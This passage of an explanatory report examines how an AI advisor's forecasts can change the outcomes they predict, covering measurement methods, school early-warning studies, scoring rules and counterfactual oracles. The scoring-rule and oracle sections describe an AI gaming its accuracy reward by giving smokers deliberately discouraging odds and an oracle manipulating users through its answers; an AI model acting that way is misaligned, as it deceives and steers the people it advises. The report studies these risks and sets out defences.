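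Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study such effects, so they used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's data (*p* = 0.87). Even in the men's data, tests on samples of 100,000 detected the effect only 52% of the time. This example mainly shows how hard small effects are to detect, because a position on a page is not a forecast about anyone. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a prediction model where a test would be too costly or unethical and no other method is available.

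### Crossing what people hear with what is true

A balanced placebo design separates the effect of a belief from the effect of the facts. In an alcohol study, some people expect alcohol and others expect plain tonic water, and within each group some get alcohol and the rest get tonic water. Turnwald's genetic experiments followed the same logic, although the researchers could assign only what people heard about their genes, not the genes themselves.

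To use this design with an AI advisor, researchers would first record its actual predictions, then choose at random which prediction it gives each person. The table shows invented results for the share of students who drop a course.

| | Hears "you will probably drop it" | Hears "you will probably finish" |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor expects the student to drop it | 70% | 58% |
| Advisor expects the student to finish | 42% | 30% |

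An honest advisor produces only the 70% and 30% results, and the 40-point gap between them looks like accurate prediction. The other two results show that 28 of those points come from real differences between the students and 12 from the forecasts they heard. Adding a group of students who hear no forecast would also show whether false forecasts influence people as much as true ones.

If people see through the false statements, the method underestimates the influence of forecasts that people do believe. Someone who has drunk several glasses of vodka will notice the alcohol, and a student with excellent marks may not believe that she is about to drop out. The ethical problem is more serious, because the advisor has to tell half of the students the opposite of what it expects. Researchers can justify that in a short game with small stakes and an explanation afterwards, but it is hard to justify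 for a decision about someone's education.

### Small random changes to a forecast

A gentler method is to change each forecast slightly. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed it for systems such as search engines, where one model's predictions can affect the data that it later uses. The system adds a small random number to each prediction and records it. This number has nothing to do with the person or web page concerned, so if later results rise and fall with it, the prediction must have influenced them. If the influence is proportional to the prediction, its strength is

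$$b = \frac{\text{covariance of the later result with the random number}}{\text{variance of the random number}}$$

Suppose that *b* is 0.2, so that raising a forecast by ten points makes two more students in 100 drop the course. If the advisor randomly moves forecasts of around 65% up or down by five points, researchers need about 18,000 students for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it moves them up or down by ten points, they need about 4,500.

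Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated feedback to past data from a search engine, and recovered roughly the right pattern. This shows that the method can work, but not that the search engine's predictions influenced anything. The method also misses any influence that is the same whatever the forecast. If hearing 60% makes students think about dropping out as much as hearing 70% does, only a comparison with sealed predictions will reveal the effect.

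*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes this technique as "secretly injecting a noise term", and notes that more noise makes the feedback easier to measure but the predictions worse. A slightly worse search result does a user little harm, but a student deciding whether to leave university has more at stake. An advisor that deliberately moves a figure away from its best estimate is also being slightly dishonest, even if the figure stays within the margin of error.

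A more defensible test would use uncertainty that already exists. If two equally accurate models put a student's chance of dropping out at 62% and 68%, the advisor has no reason to prefer either figure and can show one at random without misrepresenting the evidence. AI chatbots also generate their answers partly at random, so the same question can produce different forecasts. A company could record several answers and show the user one of them at random. Researchers should still tell users that they are in a study, and should avoid decisions, such as a choice of medical treatment, where a difference of a few percentage points might cause serious harm.

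### Cut-offs and model updates

Institutions sometimes create a natural experiment by using a cut-off score to assign labels. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but receive different labels, so a sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off suggests that the label had an effect.

Researchers have tested a school dropout score this way. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and gave schools a label of low, moderate or high risk for each pupil. It was accurate in that nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But the state wanted its high-risk predictions to turn out wrong, because the labels were meant to direct help to those pupils. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs in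 *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

| Change in label | Pupils near the cut-off | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both estimates point towards self-defeating predictions, but neither is statistically significant. The state had scores and graduation results for about 215,000 pupils, yet only a few thousand in districts that used the system were close enough to a cut-off to be useful.

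Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of a prediction. A high-risk label might bring a pupil extra tutoring while also lowering teachers' expectations, and the two effects could partly cancel. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state neither prescribed how schools should respond to the scores nor systematically recorded what they did, so nobody can separate these effects afterwards.

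Two randomised trials of similar systems have the same limitation. They tested whether adopting a system helped a school, not how a forecast affects the pupil it describes. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

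Results at a cut-off apply only to people near it, and they compare one label with the next rather than with no label. Other things may also change at the cut-off. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) found that students who narrowly failed their first attempt at a course were less likely to drop out over the next one or two years than students who narrowly passed. Failing may also change what a student has to do next, such as retaking an exam, so the result doesn't establish that bad news made students more determined. These students also received a grade rather than a forecast.

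Model updates offer another natural experiment. When a company replaces its model, forecasts change for some kinds of user and stay the same for others. If outcomes change only for the first group, the forecasts may be responsible. Researchers can run the old model on new users to see what it would have predicted for them. However, an update to an AI advisor usually also changes its tone and recommendations, which might affect users more than the forecast does. Giving the new model to a random group of users first would rule out changes over time as the explanation, but not the changes in tone and recommendations.

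### Treating past predictions as causes

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when researchers can detect influence from ordinary records, without a new experiment. The method trains a second model to predict each person's outcome from the facts that the original model used and the prediction it made. If the prediction affects the outcome, the second model should estimate the size of the effect.

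This often fails because the original prediction depends entirely on the same facts. Suppose that a student's risk of dropping out depends on the number of classes missed, *x*, and on the forecast, *p*:

$$\text{risk} = ax + bp$$

Suppose a student's risk of dropping out is *ax* + *bp*, where *x* is the number of classes missed, *p* is the advisor's forecast, and *b* is the influence of the forecast. If the advisor always calculates its forecast as *p* = *cx*, the risk is (*a* + *bc*)*x*. We can estimate *a* + *bc* from the records, but not *b* alone. Students who miss more classes always receive worse forecasts, so nobody can tell from the records whether the absences or the forecasts lead them to drop out.

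Random variation in the forecasts solves this problem, and sudden jumps at a cut-off can help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that the method can work if the original model is more complicated than the process it predicts. For example, suppose that the forecast is *p* = *cx* + *kx*², so that it follows a curve:

$$\text{risk} = (a + bc)x + bkx^2$$

If each missed class directly adds the same amount to the risk, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast. Dividing the outcomes' curvature, *bk*, by the forecast's curvature, *k*, gives *b*, the strength of the forecast's influence. But if the tenth missed class does more harm than the first, the method will wrongly count the extra harm as influence.

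Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census data with simulated influence. It worked when their conditions held, but otherwise, including the original prediction made the second model worse at handling new predictions. The tests cannot show how often the conditions hold in practice.

The method also requires a record of every prediction and of the information the model had when making it. An AI advisor's forecast may depend on an entire conversation, so the record would have to include it. If a student sounds miserable, the advisor may give her a worse forecast, and she may also be more likely to drop out. A researcher who has only her age and marks could mistake the effect of her misery for the effect of the forecast.

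### How far a platform could move its users

The effect of a company's present forecasts may be smaller than the effect it could have if it changed them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure the second of these:

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{expected distance between } y_i \text{ and } y_i(f)$$

Here *N* is the number of users and *f* is any change the company could make. For each user *i*, *y*ᵢ is their present behaviour and *y*ᵢ(*f*) is what they would do after change *f*. For each possible change, the formula averages the distance between the two across all users, and performative power is the largest of these averages.

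Any one experiment gives only a minimum estimate of the company's power over a choice. If showing a discouraging forecast makes four more students in 100 drop a course, that power is at least 0.04. It could be higher because another change might have a larger effect. Opposite reactions may also cancel out in the average, although the definition counts both.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%. In a thought experiment, they combine this figure with assumptions about how much of a website's traffic comes from Google and how often the site ranks near the top, and calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. An AI advisor's overall influence also depends on how many people use it. If 20% of a college's applicants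 consult it, and its forecasts change the choices of 4% of those, it changes the choices of fewer than 1% of all applicants.

In the simple economic model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, personalisation increases a company's power and competition reduces it. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power, because users can switch. That seems too optimistic for AI advice, because a user who doesn't realise that a forecast influenced her has no reason to switch, and switching makes little difference if both advisors tell her the same thing.

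### Who has the data

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses sealed predictions to study a deployed AI advisor. One likely obstacle is that different organisations hold the necessary data. The AI company has the forecasts and conversations, and it can randomise what each user sees. But the company usually doesn't know whether a student finished her course, while the college does. In Wisconsin, the education department had the scores, the graduation results and records of which districts logged on, but no records of what schools did for each pupil.

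Asking users what happened would be cheaper than getting records from colleges, but people who remember a forecast may report their behaviour differently because of it. It would be more reliable for the company to deposit its forecasts with an independent research group before the outcomes are known. Colleges could then send consenting users' records directly to the group, which would publish the result whatever it was. This would also prevent the company from choosing which forecasts to count.

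Outside researchers can do some of this without the company's help, as in the browser-extension experiment on search results. They could recruit volunteers, get a forecast for each from a public AI advisor, and show a random half of them their forecasts. But to detect a realistic effect on a yes-or-no choice, they would need at least 5,000 volunteers, and they would have to stop the other half from asking the same advisor themselves.

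## What an AI advisor should do when its forecast may change the outcome

A woman who has smoked for twenty years plans to stop next month and asks an AI advisor whether she will succeed. She has tried twice before and started again within weeks. Suppose that 30 in 100 people like her who take medication and see a counsellor are still not smoking six months later, compared with 15 in 100 who try alone. About two thirds get help, so 25 in 100 succeed overall. (These figures are invented.) The advisor could answer in several ways.

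| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare probability | "You have a 25% chance of stopping." |
| Conditional forecast | "About 30% if you take medication and see a counsellor, about 15% if you try alone." |
| Range with its reference group | "Of 100 long-term smokers who had already tried twice, between 15 and 35 stopped for six months." |
| Encouragement above the evidence | "This time you'll do it." |
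| No forecast | "I'd rather not guess, but I can help you make a plan." |

### Five answers to one smoker

Giving the smoker only the probability is honest and answers her question, but she may misread it. In the election experiments, people who saw only a candidate's chance of winning expected a landslide, and the smoker may take "25%" to mean that she is bound to fail. The number also doesn't show that her chances depend on a choice she has not yet made.

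If the number puts her off getting help, she is more likely to fail. By the earlier estimate of a single forecast's influence, 2 to 4 fewer smokers in 100 would get help. If the help really accounts for the 15-point difference, then for every million smokers who asked, 3,000 to 6,000 more would still be smoking. The forecast might also weaken her resolve directly, though the trials of real genetic results were too imprecise to show whether bad news makes smokers less likely to quit.

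The conditional forecast avoids much of this problem and tells her something she can use. If the advisor's answer affects her only by changing whether she gets help, both figures stay correct whatever she decides. They would shift a little if the answer also changed how hard she tried. A more common error would be to treat the gap between the figures as the effect of the help. People who see a counsellor may already be keener to stop, so the advisor should take the difference from randomised trials or warn her that the figures compare different kinds of people. The advisor can also steer her by choosing which conditions to mention, for example by leaving out a treatment she would have preferred.

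Naming the reference group lets her challenge the forecast. She may know that both earlier attempts came during a divorce, which the advisor's data do not show. But the choice of group affects the forecast, and an advisor could cheer her up by picking a group with a better record, without telling her anything false. Giving a range may help less than one would hope, since including a margin of error in election forecasts did not change what people concluded from them.

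Some medical research supports giving people more encouragement than the evidence warrants. In the family doctor's experiment, patients did better after a confident prediction than after an uncertain one, perhaps because the uncertainty worried them. In the smartwatch experiment, inflated step counts had little effect, while reduced counts did harm. Avoiding needless discouragement therefore probably matters more than adding optimism. Inflated odds may also make a smoker so certain of success that she decides she does not need medication, and if she starts smoking again, she has good reason to doubt the advisor's next answer. She would also be basing her decision on odds higher than the advisor's actual estimate. The advisor can encourage her without inflating the odds by saying, "You went three weeks last time, so you know you can get through the first few days."

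Giving no forecast is less safe than it looks, because the person asking may take silence to mean that the advisor expects the worst. She also misses the most useful fact available, that people who get help succeed twice as often. An advisor that keeps quiet because it thinks she could not cope with the number is making a decision that belongs to her. Declining is reasonable when the advisor has no good evidence, or when she would rather not know.

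The advisor should probably first ask the person whether she wants to hear the odds and what she expects herself, then give a conditional forecast and name the reference group it is based on. In the game-show experiment, an algorithm's rating influenced people much less when they had already watched the clip, so forming her own view first should somewhat reduce the forecast's influence on her. Asking people to predict their own behaviour also seems to help them slightly.

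### What can be wrong with a prediction that comes true

Suppose the advisor tells the smoker only that she probably won't manage to quit. She doesn't bother with medication, and six months later she is still smoking. The prediction was true, so it isn't obvious what the advisor did wrong.

King and Mertens argue that such cases usually begin with a "process mistake", in which someone treats a thing they can influence as if they could not. The advisor treated her success as a fact about her that it could infer from data, and she made the same mistake when she planned around its answer. Nobody intended her to fail, and it is hard to hold anybody to account because the advisor's developer could sincerely say that the advisor had only made a prediction, and she could sincerely say that she had only relied on it.

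The match between prediction and outcome then causes further mistakes. She may trust the advisor more because it was right, and so rely more on its next prediction. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. If the developer also trains the next model on her result, similar smokers may get gloomier predictions. King and Mertens call this an outcome feedback loop, and consider it more powerful because it changes the predictions as well as people's trust in them.

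How serious this is depends on how precise the predictions are and how strongly people react. Suppose that the share of smokers who succeed after hearing a forecast *p* is

$$f(p) = 0.18 + 0.2p$$

This example assumes a stronger reaction to forecasts than the evidence suggests, to make the effects visible. If a faulty model gives everyone a 5% chance, 19% succeed. The developer can see that the forecast was wrong, and repeated retraining brings it to 22.5%, which matches the resulting success rate. But if the faulty model's output is only "you probably won't manage it", it is right 81% of the time and nobody has a reason to look for the fault. King and Mertens's criticism therefore applies most strongly to vague predictions and to cases like the comatose patient.

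One recommendation is that the people who make predictions work more closely with the people who use them, so that somebody keeps track of the whole process. An AI advisor can do this more easily than a credit-scoring agency because it can both give the forecast and help with the plan that follows.

### Choosing between two predictions that would both come true

Suppose a lighter smoker would have a 50% chance of stopping if nobody made a prediction. If an advisor tells 100 such people that they will probably stop, perhaps 52 will. If it tells them that they probably won't, perhaps 48 will, so either prediction would be right more often than wrong.

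The advisor has good reason to choose the hopeful forecast. Both forecasts are equally accurate, and refusing to answer could affect the smoker too. She has said she wants to stop, so it would be strange to choose the forecast that makes this less likely.

The argument applies to few people, however. If a prediction moves outcomes by 2 to 4 points in either direction, either "you will probably succeed" or "you will probably fail" would prove right only for people whose chance would otherwise be between about 46% and 54%. Several exact percentages could each prove right only if people reacted far more strongly to forecasts than experiments suggest. The woman who has smoked for twenty years is far from either case, so telling her that she will probably succeed would be false.

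The advisor also has to know which outcome the user wants. This is easy to tell when someone asks about quitting smoking, but someone who asks whether her marriage will last may not have decided whether she wants it to. The company running the advisor might prefer the prediction that keeps her subscribing, and nobody could tell from the advisor's accuracy record that the prediction had been chosen for that reason.

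Openness would address this, but King and Mertens doubt that a deliberate self-fulfilling prediction can still work once its purpose is disclosed. They argue that it works only while somebody fails to realise what is happening, and that once everyone treats it as a means of producing the outcome, it is no longer a prediction. They exclude deliberate placebo effects from their analysis. Their argument is right about "This time you'll do it", which becomes a pep talk once the smoker knows why the advisor said it. It is less convincing where either of two predictions would come true if made, because the advisor has already used the evidence to rule out the false ones. Even then, the advisor would do better to tell the smoker that her chances are about even and that expecting to succeed may help a little, which is accurate and hides nothing.

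### Why rewarding accuracy can go wrong

Developers face a version of this problem when they decide how to reward an AI for its forecasts. They usually use a proper scoring rule, commonly squared error, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it believes. But this guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* quotes John McCarthy stating this assumption in 1956.

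If forecasts do influence events, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1 - f(p)\big)$$

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the share of people who succeed. The second part measures how unpredictable each person's outcome is, and it shrinks as that share approaches 0% or 100%. An AI can therefore gain by steering people, as the lender did when it exaggerated its borrowers' risk. The table assumes the same reaction to the forecast as before, and that 25% of smokers would succeed without a forecast.

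| Forecast | Share who succeed after hearing it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (correct if nobody hears it) | 23.0% | 0.178 |
| 22.5% (correct once people hear it) | 22.5% | 0.174 |
| 13% (best score) | 20.6% | 0.169 |

The AI gets its best score by telling smokers that they have a 13% chance of quitting, although nearly 21% of those who hear this succeed. Fewer of them quit because of the low forecast. For people with a better than even chance, the same scoring rule would reward overstating it. An AI trained this way would therefore tend to discourage the people who already find quitting hardest.

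Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is a general problem and set limits on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. They also prove that it can be nearly eliminated for yes-or-no questions, provided that there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. A suitable rule makes inaccuracy cost much more than the AI could gain by changing the outcome. One such rule is

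$$S = e^{20p}\,\big(1 + 20(y - p)\big)$$

where *y* is 1 if the smoker stops and 0 if she does not. Under this rule, the AI's best forecast in the example is 23.75%, and 22.75% of smokers then succeed. The gap is one percentage point, compared with more than seven under squared error. Replacing 20 with a larger number would make it smaller still.

The correction would be hard to use in practice. Under this rule, an honest forecast of 90% scores nearly nine million times as much as an honest forecast of 10%, so smokers with poor chances of quitting would have little influence on training. Where several forecasts would each come true, the rule also favours the highest, whether or not the user wants that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can give the same guarantee for more than two outcomes, and even the smoker's question has three natural answers, since she might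 stop, cut down or carry on as before.

They also show that an AI would report an accurate forecast, 22.5% in the example, if it looked for a performatively stable forecast instead of the best score. Chan (2022) finds a similar problem in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, using a model in which someone can audit the forecaster. Ordinary proper scoring rules don't deter manipulation in that model, but a simple class of alternatives does.

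Conditional forecasts are the most useful kind of answer for the smoker, but the AI still needs a suitable reward for making them. A developer could score only the forecast for the option the smoker chose, such as the 30% if the smoker got help. But honest forecasts have an average squared error of 0.21 for people who get help and 0.13 for people who try alone, because failure is easier to predict when it is more common. The AI could then improve its score by understating the value of medication, so that fewer people took it.

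### Forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose removing the AI's incentive to influence people. They feared that a very capable oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, might manipulate its users through its answers. To prevent this, their counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody will read it.

In the smoker's case, it would work like this. The AI records a forecast for every smoker who asks. A random device then seals a few of them, which is called an erasure event. Six months later, the developer scores the AI on the hidden forecasts alone:

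$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy score} & \text{if nobody saw the answer} \\ 0 & \text{if somebody saw it} \end{cases}$$

The AI doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be hidden. It can earn a reward only when its answer could not have influenced the smoker, so its best strategy is to give the forecast that would be accurate if she saw no answer, which is 25% in the example.

This works especially well for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an AI to identify risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating. If the advisor tells the smoker that she will probably start again at her sister's wedding, she can plan for the wedding and prove it wrong. An AI scored on forecasts that people had read would be penalised if this useful warning worked, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

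The main limitation is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. After hearing 25%, only 23% of the smokers succeed. This hardly matters when people react weakly, but the answer could be badly wrong in something like a bank run, where everyone acts on the forecast. The oracle also isn't rewarded for what happens after people read its answers, so it has no incentive to help them, for example by avoiding needlessly discouraging phrases.

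If the developer hides one forecast in 100, it can score the AI on only 1% of cases, and those hidden forecasts have the same weaknesses as other sealed predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding answers from real people by erasing them only in an imagined world that the AI uses for planning. But then nobody observes what people do without an answer, so the forecasts are harder to check.

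Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. For instance, an advisor might have to choose one of five prepared answers, each giving a range of probabilities. It could not then search for the sentence that would most affect this smoker, though it could still choose the wrong range. This restriction is also hard to combine with the long conversations that make an AI advisor useful.

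### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

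These principles weigh against telling the smoker that she is sure to succeed, but they fit well with giving her a conditional forecast. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage from OpenAI on predictions about the user, which gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise considerations and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

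That passage limits how the model may act on a prediction. If the model expects the smoker to abandon her attempt to quit, it should not quietly change her plan to cutting down. The passage leaves open whether the model should tell her what it expects, and how to allow for the effect of telling her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The angry email example is similarly little help with forecasts, because the model can list reasons for and against sending the email without predicting anything.

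OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, says that the company does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, partly because it values human autonomy. On that view, if a smoker would quit when told they will and keep smoking when told they won't, a model may choose the hopeful prediction because the smoker wants to stop, but not because it thinks fewer smokers would be better for society.

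Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, and to avoid even white lies. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing. These principles are firmer than OpenAI's in ruling out encouragement that goes beyond the evidence. The disclosure test would also allow the advisor to tell the lighter smoker that her chances are even and that confidence may help. But the principles are general, and do not specify whether a model should forecast what would happen without its answer or what will happen once the user has heard it.

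Published principles also describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing.

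Either company could add a rule for forecasts about the user. When a user asks how likely she is to succeed, the model could give the odds for each realistic course of action, name the group those odds are based on, and mention any sizeable effect that hearing them might have. The company could then use sealed predictions to check whether the answers were still changing what people did.
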